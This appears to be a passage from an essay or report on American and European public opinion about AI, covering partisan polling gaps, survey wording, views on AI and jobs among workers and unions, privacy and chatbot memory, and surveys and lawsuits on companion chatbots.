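The parties' similar levels of concern may still be temporary. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. Republicans then became less concerned and Democrats more so, and the two were at about the same level in the June 2025 survey. Early in 2026, 47% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans told Annenberg that AI's effect on the country would be negative. Because Annenberg asked a different question, this doesn't prove that Democrats are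 now more concerned than Republicans, but it is what one would expect if they were.

### What a politician's name does to the answer

A Democrat who has never thought about AI can answer the question about Harris based on her opinion of Trump, because the question isn't about what the rules on AI should be.

The rest of the survey suggests that many people answered out of party loyalty. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports whether people thought Harris would have done better than Trump on eight subjects, including AI regulation. On the situation in Venezuela, which few Americans can have studied closely, 83% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said she would have done better. The center stresses that AI regulation had the smallest gap between the parties, at 65 points, and the largest share of people who thought Harris would have done about the same as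 Trump, at 24%. But the gap on prescription drug prices, which the parties have fought over for decades, was 66 points, so the slightly smaller gap on AI is weak evidence that the subject is still politically new.

Pollsters have produced party gaps on subjects that don't exist. In 1978 the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which the researchers had invented, should be repealed. Some people said they had no opinion, and the rest split about evenly. In 1995 the Washington Post asked about the act again, but said that President Clinton wanted to repeal it. Democrats tended to favor repeal and Republicans to oppose it, according to Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* (2017).

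The same thing happens in Britain. In 2013, the polling company YouGov asked voters about the invented act. Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* gives the results for Labour supporters. With no party named, 12% wanted to repeal the act and 11% wanted to keep it. When YouGov said that some Conservative politicians favored repeal, 10% wanted it and 24% opposed it. When it said that Labour politicians favored repeal, 19% wanted it and 4% opposed it. These groups were small, so the figures are rough.

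YouGov's *Partisanship high in UK* (2013) concluded from the experiment that British voters were partisan, but less so than Americans, since 39% of Republicans had opposed repeal when told that Barack Obama favored it. The comparison is shaky because the American version named the president, while the British one mentioned only "some" politicians, and a famous name probably has more effect. In a later British experiment, YouGov found that attaching the name of Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, to popular policies made them less popular with people who planned to vote for other parties.

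Names also change answers about real laws that people have argued over for years. In September 2013, 46% of Americans disapproved of "Obamacare" and 37% disapproved of the "Affordable Care Act", which is the same law. So an opinion that shifts with a name can still be real. Some people had views on both the law and Obama, and the wording affected which view they used.

Leaving speakers' names off their statements shows how people respond to the argument itself. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, an Institute for Family Studies survey of almost 6,200 people, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters anonymous statements about AI by well-known people. Of these voters, 44% agreed with an attack on AI as an enemy of the working man, and 32% agreed with praise of AI as perhaps the best thing civilization has created. The attack came from Senator Josh Hawley and the praise from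 Marc Andreessen, both on the Republican side. Democrats might well have agreed less with both statements if they had seen the names.

The survey also included an experiment in which each voter heard about one hypothetical candidate, with a randomly chosen party and position on AI, and said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that person. Both Trump and Harris voters favored candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. Republicans in the most Republican states disliked Republican candidates who supported preemption, meaning laws that would stop states from regulating AI, while Republicans in Democratic states rather liked them. The institute, which has campaigned against preemption, concluded that no pro-AI position wins votes, but this result doesn't support so broad a claim.

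### Gaps that change direction with the president

Democrats now trust the government to regulate AI less than Republicans do, a recent reversal. The figures below, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), are the shares of each party with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
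| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% |

Party explained about 3% of the variance in answers about government in 2024 and about 2% in 2026. A researcher who tracked only the size of the gap would have missed that the parties had swapped sides. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Trump during the second, so many people were probably judging the president. In March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, while 36% trusted the United States.

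The partisan gap over regulation hasn't reversed in the same way. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, found Republicans less supportive of regulating AI than Democrats, although most Republicans also supported it by the second survey. Officials are not ordinary voters, but Annenberg's 2026 survey found a gap in the same direction under a different president. The gap looks more like the old disagreement over how far government should control business, which doesn't reverse when the president changes.

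Views of some companies are also dividing by party. Axios, a news outlet, publishes a yearly ranking of corporate reputations with the Harris Poll. In 2024 OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 it was 12 points higher, according to Axios (2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Trump administration over military uses of its models, had a gap of only 1 point and ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Anthropic's case alone can't establish that people judge an AI company by its political allies. The variance formula also doesn't apply to these scores, because they aren't percentages of people.

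### The same people, four months later

The best available test of stability comes from the Annenberg center, which reinterviewed 1,241 of its respondents in June and July 2026. The August edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.64 between each person's two answers about AI's likely effect on the country.

A correlation of 0.64 is respectable. Random answers would have produced a correlation near zero, and the figure for how often people said they used AI, which they presumably have some idea of, was almost the same, at 0.66. But the interviews were only four months apart, much less than Converse's two years. The 0.64 also covers only 1,089 people, apparently because the center left out anyone who said "not sure" in either interview, and those are the people most likely to lack an opinion.

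Answers about building data centers nearby were less stable, with a correlation of 0.55, but this was partly because people changed their minds. Opposition rose from 49% to 61%, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). It rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Random answers mostly cancel out, so they would not have moved both parties so far in the same direction.

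The technology alone does not explain the opposition to data centers. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), a set of polling slides for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, describes it as unique to the United States so far.

The second Annenberg report also shows how much a party gap can depend on the way people are sorted into parties. When the center first published its results for early 2026, 47% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans expected AI's effect to be negative, a gap of 12 points. In August it published results from the same interviews using a slightly different sorting method, and the figures became 45% and 38%, a gap of 7 points.

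### Wording and "don't know"

Toscano and Stone's survey for the Institute for Family Studies found that 71% of voters had a negative view of AI. A few weeks later, Annenberg found that 42% of its respondents did. The samples differed, and so did the answer choices. The institute asked whether AI was "a big threat", "concerning", "intriguing" or "exciting". Annenberg let people say that AI's effects would be equally good and bad, and 32% did. Many people with mixed feelings would probably have picked "concerning" from the institute's list.

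Pew's questions about regulation have a similar problem. In March 2025, 47% of Americans had little or no trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI. When Pew asked about confidence in "the U.S. government" instead, 62% had little or none in 2024 and 67% in 2026. The March survey falls between those two dates, so the wording probably explains most of the difference. But with either wording, Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans once Trump was president.

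"Don't know" answers can show that people share a worry without having settled on a policy. In Annenberg's survey, only 1% were unsure whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Another 52% chose the federal government and 15% chose the states. The Institute for Family Studies reports that 62% of voters want states to be free to regulate AI. These views are compatible, since the federal government could lead while states also regulate. But quoting only one of these polls could make the public look firmly committed on who should regulate AI, even though a third of Annenberg's respondents were unsure who should lead.

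A low share of "don't know" answers is weaker evidence than a high one. When HuffPost and YouGov asked Americans about the "Ukraine Administrative Adjustment Act of 2005", which doesn't exist, 76% said they didn't know enough to answer, but nearly a quarter gave an opinion.

Middle answers are harder to interpret. In the Wisconsin survey, 37% neither agreed nor disagreed that creating AI is a matter of right and wrong. Some may have been torn, and others may never have considered it. Almost 70% agreed that AI would have harmful unintended consequences and 52% that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent. To find real inconsistency, researchers need to compare each person's answers, as Converse did, and published totals don't allow that.

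### Opinions and interests

Mansbridge writes about unsettled interests, which people can have even when their opinions are firm. A warehouse worker might tell pollsters for ten years that she distrusts AI at work without ever considering that software which logs her breaks would also produce the records she needs to prove that her manager underpaid her. Her opinion would pass a test of stability, but she hasn't worked out what she stands to gain or lose. If she did, she might change her mind about some uses of the software.

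Experience with AI seems to matter, although it is hard to say how much. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. The difference remained after the center controlled for party, age, education and several other factors. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. But heavy users were almost as opposed to local data centers as non-users were, and just as worried about privacy.

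Privacy is a widely shared worry. In the same survey, 69% of people expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security and only 6% expected it to help, with large majorities in both parties expecting harm. People who share this worry may still disagree about what a chatbot should do. If a user mentions suicide, some would want the company to alert somebody, and others would see that as the intrusion they feared. A convener can find out which view people hold by presenting such cases and asking what they would give up.

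The last thing to check is whether an organization speaks for the group. To do that, it must have asked the members for their views, and they must be able to remove its leaders, as union members usually can. The Institute for Family Studies can report what parents told its pollsters, but parents didn't choose it to represent them. Converse noticed that groups with buildings, meetings and officers, such as churches, are more visible than social classes, which have none. People who talk to chatbots for company are less visible still, and some of them may not think of themselves as a group.

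Strong opinion can also form before any organization exists. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, who works on the Annenberg surveys, says opposition to data centers is widespread in places with and without organized campaigns, according to WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*. A convener can ask a campaign's leaders what their members have agreed on. If a town has no campaign, its residents may be just as angry, but she will have to find them herself and cannot assume they want the same thing.

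## AI at work and AI surveillance

Labor is a good place to check whether questions about AI follow old divides. If they do, it should happen early where organizations such as unions already exist. Warehouse workers can sometimes turn to a union, unlike residents of a town without a campaign. Privacy is another good place to check, because people were arguing about wiretaps and databases long before chatbots existed.

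Questions about AI at work fit an existing social divide more clearly than questions about AI surveillance do. The divide between owners and workers is clear, though only about one American worker in ten now belongs to a union. Privacy has campaigners and laws, but it is hard to say which social group supports it.

### Four beliefs about AI and jobs

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT and read about a company that used this kind of software. They then predicted what would happen to the company's profits, the demand for its products, their quality and price, and the number, skills and wages of its workers.

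The researchers sorted the answers with latent class analysis, a method for finding hidden groups of people who answer a set of questions in similar ways. They had to choose the number of groups themselves and settled on four, partly because each additional group improved the fit less than the one before.

| Type | Share | What they expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Companies profit, but AI replaces workers' skills, wages and hiring fall, and products get worse and cost more |
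| Complementers | 33.5% | AI makes workers better at their jobs and improves products, though prices rise and hiring falls |
| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know |
| Skeptics | 12% | AI makes little difference |

Respondents could also choose up to three of ten policies. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular. Substituters were more likely than Complementers to choose AI taxes, AI regulation and cuts in immigration, and less likely to choose education and retraining. Oddly, Complementers were more likely to choose trade restrictions. The limit of three may explain this, since a Substituter who chose an AI tax, AI regulation and lower immigration could not also choose trade restrictions.

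These beliefs were linked to past votes, but in different directions in the two countries. American Substituters were more likely than American Complementers to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020. Canadian Substituters were more likely than Canadian Complementers to have voted in 2021 for the New Democratic Party, which has long had ties to unions. If views on AI followed the old divide between workers and owners, people who expect AI to replace workers should lean toward the unions' side in both countries, but they did so only in Canada. Education may explain part of the American result, since Complementers were more likely to have degrees and American graduates now lean Democratic.

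In *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, a summary of the study for the news site PsyPost, Dolan (2026) wrote that current political debates would absorb AI. Borwein and colleagues are less certain. In their abstract they describe the beliefs as polarizing voters along existing party lines, but in their discussion they call AI's partisan valence "far from settled". They point out that since the survey the Trump administration has allied itself with AI companies, while many Republican voters probably still expect AI to replace workers. Dolan also writes that the optimists expect lower prices, but Complementers mostly expected prices to rise.

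Republican leaders might keep the support of both the companies and the worried voters by blaming job losses on immigrants. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, the researchers describe another part of the same survey, in which people rated possible responses to job losses on a five-point scale. Regulation of AI had broad support in every party. Republicans gave limits on immigration an average of 4.0 and retraining only about 3.5, which contradicts the article's claim that respondents of every party liked retraining best.

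Nobody yet knows how long people keep these beliefs. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, Magistro plans four surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months. Unless she reinterviews the same people, the surveys will show whether the shares of the four types change, but not how many individuals switch. The types also have no group identity or organization, so a convener who wants to hear from Substituters has no representative body to contact.

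### Party, education and the use of AI

In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used repeated Gallup surveys of 17,369 workers and found that Democrats use AI at work more often than Republicans. In late 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used it at least a few times a week. By early 2026, the shares were 30.1% and 25%, according to the paper's revised version.

But 57% of the Democrats in the sample had degrees, compared with 30% of the Republicans, and graduates use AI more. Bloom and Makridis recalculated the gap for 2024 and 2025 after adjusting for such differences.

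| Adjusted for | Democrats' lead in frequent use |
|---|---|
| Survey date only | 4.8 points |
| Survey date and education | 0.8 points (not statistically significant) |
| Survey date, personal characteristics, education, occupation and industry | −2.1 points |

If anything, a Republican uses AI slightly more than a Democrat of similar background in a similar job. Bloom and Makridis conclude that the gap in use reflects where people work and what skills they have, and has little to do with ideology.

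This is convincing about use, but it doesn't rule out a political divide. Democratic and Republican voters now differ so much in education that an issue dividing graduates from everyone else would also divide many Democrats from many Republicans, even if party had no effect of its own. Use is also a poor guide to what people want from AI, since an accountant may use it every day because her manager insists.

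Beliefs about job loss may be starting to divide along party lines. Through 2025, Bloom and Makridis found that 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought technology or AI was likely to eliminate their own job within five years, a difference that could easily be chance. By early 2026 the gap had grown to 4.2 points, and it remained after accounting for education and occupation. Democrats are probably more worried. In a poll of 4,531 adults reported in The State of AI, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about someone in their household losing a job because of AI.

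Even so, party explains only about 2% of the variance in answers to the household question, and less than half of 1% for the question with the 4.2-point gap. Many Republicans are worried, and Annenberg's respondents in both parties shared the worry about jobs.

### Graduates on the workers' side

Earlier waves of automation mostly replaced routine work done by people without degrees, but AI can do much of what graduates do, such as research, programming and drafting. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) combines Anthropic's data on how people use its model Claude with the mix of jobs in each US county. Of the 100 counties most exposed to AI, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, including Manhattan and San Francisco.

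The differences between places are modest. Muro and colleagues put exposure to AI at 13% to 17% in states such as Massachusetts and California, and at 10% or 11% in states such as Mississippi and Wyoming. County figures can't show how the exposed workers voted. A job can also be exposed to AI without being at risk from it.

AI may already be doing some harm to young workers. In *Highlights from the new revision of "Canaries in the Coal Mine?"*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement in payroll records, but they found that employment of young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI was falling further behind through the middle of 2026.

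AI could change who sides with labor. Suppose a law firm lets a 24-year-old paralegal go because software can do her work, and a 50-year-old partner earns more as a result. Both have degrees and both may vote Democratic, but on AI at work she has more in common with a warehouse worker than with him. If enough people like her come to see themselves as workers, AI could revive the old divide between labor and capital, this time within the educated professions.

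That would take organization, and most paralegals have no union. A paralegal may not have decided whether she wants limits on the software, money for retraining or a share of what the firm saves. It is also not settled which politicians will seek her support. Fortune (2026) quotes Rebecca Lissner, a former Biden adviser, who thinks either party could take up the discontent over AI.

Elected politicians may be poor judges of what such workers fear. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often thought AI would help workers do their jobs, while constituents were more likely to think it would replace workers. Differences in the makeup of the two groups did not explain the gap. Politicians in communities highly exposed to earlier automation were more skeptical of AI's benefits, which fits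 Mansbridge's argument that people notice more when they have seen a problem firsthand.

### What unions agree on and what divides them

In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, issued *Principles to Protect Workers*, which call for workers to have a say both when companies develop AI and when they deploy it, for unions to bargain over its use, and for penalties strong enough to deter employers. By then unions were already helping state legislators write limits on workplace algorithms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* (2025).

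Unions have not always won limits on AI at work, even with allies in office. California's legislature passed a union-backed bill in 2025 to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. In March 2026, the Trump administration proposed that Congress overturn state AI rules. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports that union leaders objected and that unions have turned to contract negotiations for protection.

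In the AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, released in May 2026, more than 90% of working people favored protections for their jobs and privacy, and they trusted unions more than either party to deliver them. But the federation was testing its own program, and almost anyone will support "protection" that appears to have no downside. The result would mean more if the pollsters had asked workers what pay or convenience they would give up for these protections.

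Unions are much less united about the AI industry itself. Data centers need electricians and pipefitters. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) found the building trades already benefiting from the boom while other unions pressed for greater protections. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) describes the same conflict between construction work now and lost jobs elsewhere. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, December 2026) reported that many unions saw reasons to back the industry.

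AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler calls AI the biggest threat to jobs in a long time, according to Arbetsvärlden's *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026). Arria (2026) reports in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that union officials who embrace AI have met resistance from their own members.

Unions have a nearly settled position on monitoring, automated firing and the right to bargain. These are long-standing interests that members recognize, and the unions that represent them are accountable to those members. But an electricians' union and a call-center workers' union may take opposite positions on whether the country should build more data centers.

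Unions also have less developed positions on how an AI system should behave. Suppose a worker asks her employer's AI assistant whether her payslip looks right, and she has been underpaid. A union would surely say that the assistant should tell her. It is harder to guess what members would say if the assistant noticed that a colleague was claiming hours he hadn't worked.

### Germany and Italy

Europeans have shown similar worries without dividing sharply over them. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States in October and early November 2024, when AI hardly featured in party platforms in either Europe or America. That has changed in the United States, where Shuler announced in April 2026 that unions would make AI a key issue in the midterm elections, according to *Labor To Make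 AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says* (Ryan, 2026).

Battiston and colleagues found that, when choosing from a list of answers, 66% of people who had read no political message expected AI to reduce jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Respondents seemed less decided when they had to describe in their own words how AI and automation were changing work, and 30% said they didn't know or gave an answer the researchers could not classify.

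Other respondents first read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by an invented politician. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People mostly moved against their earlier views, with optimists adopting more worries about jobs and pessimists dropping some of theirs. In the nanotechnology experiment by Kahan and colleagues, by contrast, balanced information made people with different outlooks disagree more.

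When Battiston and colleagues reinterviewed 2,991 people a couple of months later, they found no remaining effect on policy preferences. Participants may have returned to views they already held or forgotten what they had read. The experiment also used an invented politician, which left out the party cue, so it can't show what would happen if a leader whom voters already loved or hated took up the issue. However, among people in jobs highly exposed to AI, like the paralegal, reading the statements made opinion more polarized.

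In German firms where staff have elected a works council, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor workers' behavior or performance. A convener in Germany can therefore often find someone whom the monitored workers have chosen to speak for them on this question. EU law has also barred employers since February 2025 from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Most American workers have no equivalent to a works council, though 61% of Americans in a 2023 Pew survey opposed employers' use of AI to track workers' movements.

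### Privacy without a social group

At work, labor institutions can take up privacy questions. Elsewhere, it is harder to find a group with a shared interest in privacy. A migrant may fear deportation, a gun owner may fear a federal registry, and a woman in a state that bans abortion may fear that someone will search her messages. All three might support the same limit on surveillance but disagree about nearly everything else.

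Some Europeans tried to build parties around digital rights. The Pirate Party won about 7% of the Swedish vote in the 2009 European elections, and its German counterpart won almost 9% in Berlin in 2011. By the next Berlin election, the German party had fallen below 2%. Unlike the socialist parties, the Pirates had no unions to keep their voters together between elections, and many voters left when other issues came up.

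Surveillance has divided both parties in the US Congress fairly evenly, as two amendments in the House of Representatives show. One would have stopped the National Security Agency from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The other would have required officials to get a warrant before searching foreign-intelligence data for Americans' communications.

| House vote | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor | Variance explained by party |
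|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records, 2013 (failed 205–217) | 94 of 228 (41%) | 111 of 194 (57%) | 3% |
| Warrants, 2024 (failed 212–212) | 128 of 214 (60%) | 84 of 210 (40%) | 4% |

The parties swapped sides between the votes. A Democrat was president both times, so loyalty to the president can't be the whole explanation. Many Republicans had come to distrust the FBI after it put a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign under surveillance.

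Neither vote was about AI, but AI makes both more important. A government that once lacked the staff to read everything it collected can now have a model read it all. The old arguments about warrants and the old alliances stay almost the same when a model does the reading.

Pew Research Center found that the share of Republicans worried about how the government used their data rose from 63% in 2019, under Trump, to 77% in 2023, under Biden, while Democrats' concern hardly changed. The parties are closer on chatbots. Pew's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* reports that members of both parties worry more about too little regulation than too much.

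Privacy is therefore a weak social cleavage. Organizations such as the American Civil Liberties Union have long held detailed positions on it, but the people under surveillance don't elect the ACLU's leaders, and most of them wouldn't describe themselves as members of any group it speaks for. A convener can ask the ACLU what the law on searches should be, but the ACLU can't report a shared position of chatbot users, because they haven't agreed on one.

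### Confiding in a system that remembers

Arguments about surveillance usually concern the gathering of information that people would rather keep private, but someone who confides in a chatbot volunteers it in her own words because she wants help. A phone record might show that she called a clinic, while the chat may also include what she was afraid of, what she did about it and whom she hasn't told.

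People also tell private things to doctors, lawyers and priests, who have duties of confidentiality that the law often protects. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT have no equivalent protection. Two months earlier, a federal magistrate judge had ordered OpenAI to preserve users' chats, including deleted ones, as possible evidence in a copyright suit brought by the New York Times, even though the users had nothing to do with the dispute.

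Existing organizations can answer part of this. Civil liberties groups already have positions on police searches, and a union can say whether an employer should see what its staff type into a company chatbot, but neither has much to say about what the system itself should do with the information it stores.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot in March that she is drinking too much. In June she asks it to help her plan an office party, and it suggests a restaurant that doesn't serve alcohol. She may be touched that it remembered, or horrified, particularly if a colleague is looking at her screen. The company running the chatbot could have it forget such confessions, remember them but never bring them up unless she does, or ask her in March what she wants. Each choice has drawbacks, and none is obviously conservative or liberal.

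The conflict here is often within one person. She wants the system to have enough information about her to be useful, but she doesn't want anyone else to be able to get that information. She can't easily say in advance whether she would give up the usefulness or the privacy, because she may not learn how much she minds the system having the information until it mentions some of it.

On a panel about chatbot memory, a woman whose husband read her chats might want the system to forget by default, while a man with a brain injury might depend on it to remember what his doctor told him last week.

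## Companion chatbots

A chatbot that remembers its users can also keep them company. Apps such as Character.AI and Replika let users choose a character, name it and continue from their last conversation. But most people who turn to AI for company use an ordinary assistant. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, describes a survey of Americans who use AI for personal or emotional purposes. In the full tables (Rainie and Husser, 2026), 54% of these users said they used ChatGPT most, and 1% said Character.AI. A rule about companion chatbots will therefore often apply to assistants that people also use for work.

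A panel would have at least five questions to answer:

- May the chatbot claim to have feelings?
- May it encourage users to become attached to it?
- May it simulate sex?
- May it imitate someone who has died?
- May it do any of these things with a minor?

The same person can accept one behavior from a companion chatbot and object to another. A man who enjoys an erotic story may be angry when the chatbot pleads with him not to log off. Someone who is sure that no chatbot feels anything may still want it to say "I love you", much as people enjoy a love scene between actors. Members of the same family can also disagree. After a mother's death, her son may find comfort in a chatbot that imitates her messages, while her daughter thinks he is attributing words to their mother that she never said.

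### Who uses them

In May 2026 YouGov screened 4,031 internet-using adults for the Elon center and questioned a representative 1,000 companion users at length. The center counted people as companion users if they had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, and 27% had. The purposes included romantic chat, company when lonely and talking about feelings, but also entertainment.

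Men were a little more likely than women to be companion users (30% versus 24%). The differences by age were larger. The share was 36% among people aged 18 to 29, 38% among those aged 30 to 49, 17% among those aged 50 to 64, and 14% among the over-65s.

Democrats and Republicans made up nearly equal shares of the users, at 33% and 32%, and used chatbots in much the same way.

| Share of companion users who | All | Men | Women | Aged 18–44 | Aged 45+ | Democrats | Republicans |
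|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss their feelings with AI | 32% | 28% | 37% | 37% | 23% | 33% | 32% |
| Use it when lonely | 20% | 23% | 17% | 24% | 13% | 18% | 19% |
| Use it for romantic chat | 9% | 11% | 6% | 10% | 6% | 9% | 8% |
| Call it somewhat like a friend or confidante | 17% | 18% | 16% | 20% | 11% | 16% | 18% |

In every row, the gap between Democrats and Republicans explains less than 0.1% of the variance. Independents stand out more, since 29% of them used AI when lonely.

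Users disagree about whether their relationship with AI is personal. One told the Elon center that AI was his or her best friend, and another wrote that "the idea of it being anything personal is abhorrent to me". The share who call AI a friend also depends on how the question is worded. When interviewees were asked whether AI was a friend, 31% said yes and another 15% said it was more complicated than that. When they were offered "just a tool", "mostly a tool" and "somewhat like a friend or confidante", only 17% chose the last. Some people may use "friend" loosely, but the difference also suggests that many haven't decided what to call the relationship.

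### Why estimates of AI romance differ so much

Estimates of how many Americans have a companion relationship with a chatbot range from under 1% to over a quarter, mostly because researchers count different things. Elon's figure, 27% of internet-using adults, includes people who only wanted a chatbot to amuse them. Of that 27%, 9% had chatted romantically, or about 2.4% of all internet-using adults. That is several million people, but the estimate rests on about 90 respondents and would include someone who tried romantic chat once as a joke.

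Narrower questions give lower figures. In Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* (2025), 6% of adults said they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) asked about companionship separately from emotional support. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* asked single adults under 40 whether they had an AI partner.

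| What the survey counted | Among whom | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any of seven personal uses, including entertainment (Elon) | Internet-using adults | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice (Pew) | Adults under 30 | 20% |
| Companionship (Pew) | Adults under 30 | 7% |
| Ever felt an emotional or romantic connection (Verasight) | All adults | 6% |
| Romantic chat in the past six months (calculated from Rainie and Husser) | Internet-using adults | 2.4% |
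| Has an AI romantic partner (Institute for Family Studies) | Single adults under 40 | Under 1% |

The surveys agree more closely than the headlines suggest. One in five of Elon's companion users turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of internet-using adults. That is close to Verasight's 6% and within Pew's range for companionship, from 7% of the youngest adults to 1% of the oldest. Embarrassment about reporting this use probably lowers all these numbers. Online panels may raise some of them, since their members are comfortable answering questions on a screen.

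### The case for absorption

Several organizations already had positions they could apply to companion chatbots. The Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage, asked 2,000 adults under 40 about AI friends and lovers and compared their answers with how often they watched pornography. Among daily viewers, 21% were open to having an AI friend, compared with 8% of those who rarely or never watched. The institute also asks whether AI romance could widen the class divide in marriage. Religious conservatives might come to see chatbots as another threat to the family, while liberals might defend what adults do in private.

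Although the institute takes a clear position on AI romance, young adults' views of AI companions have so far hardly divided along political or religious lines. In the institute's survey, 14% of liberals and 9% of conservatives were open to AI friendship. The difference between the two groups accounts for about 0.6% of the variance in openness, and large majorities of both were not open to it. A quarter of respondents thought AI could replace real-life romance, and religion made no statistically significant difference to that belief.

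Child protection is a stronger case. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, complains that many chatbot bills simply copy measures from social media, such as age checks, content restrictions and bans. The campaigners are often the same too. According to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, Gonzalez developed her chatbot bill with the state's attorney general and Common Sense Media, a group that has long advised parents on films, games and apps.

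Child protection doesn't follow a social divide, since both parties champion it and no large group organizes against it. A chatbot bill framed as child protection therefore wins support from both, as happened when Washington State's legislature regulated companion chatbots in *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026). The legislature applied an existing remedy to a harm it considered new, finding that companion chatbots can imitate empathy and affection in a way that social media and video games cannot.

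The other old dispute is over free speech. In 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after forming an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that she argued for strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm without proof that it was careless. She also accused Character.AI of negligence.

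Character Technologies, the chatbot's developer, replied that the First Amendment barred the suit. Judge Anne Conway let the case proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The free-speech organization FIRE objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that her analysis was cursory and that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the amendment protects chatbot output and would probably defeat most claims like Garcia's.

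No higher court has settled the point. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the company, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families. The positions on the legal question are familiar, and they don't follow party lines very closely. When the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, the two dissenters were Stephen Breyer, a liberal, and Clarence Thomas, a conservative.

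### The case for novelty

Age and country seem to divide people more than ideology does. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 9,912 people in the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, Indonesia and Hong Kong. Of those aged 18 to 24, 48% thought that AI "intimacy companions" would improve human happiness through emotional support over the next decade, compared with a quarter of those aged 55 and over. If the two age groups were equal in size, age would explain about 6% of the variance in their answers, ten times as much as ideology did in the institute's survey.

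That comparison is rough because the institute asked what people wanted for themselves and surveyed no one over 40, while YouGov asked for a prediction. YouGov's survey, which a Tokyo media company commissioned, also used a category that ranged from chatbots to sex dolls. Still, Elon's figures on use show the same pattern, with a large gap between age groups and almost none between parties.

The youngest people aren't always the most enthusiastic. When YouGov asked about deeper connection and sexual wellbeing, 32% of those aged 18 to 24 were optimistic, compared with 38% of those aged 25 to 34. In the institute's survey, 74% of single members of Generation Z opposed AI romance, compared with 67% of single millennials.

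Differences between countries were larger still. Half of Indonesians expected AI companions to improve connection and sexual wellness, compared with 20% of Americans and 9% of Britons. Japan, at 24%, was much closer to the United States than to Indonesia, although the pollsters saw a split between Asian and Western markets.

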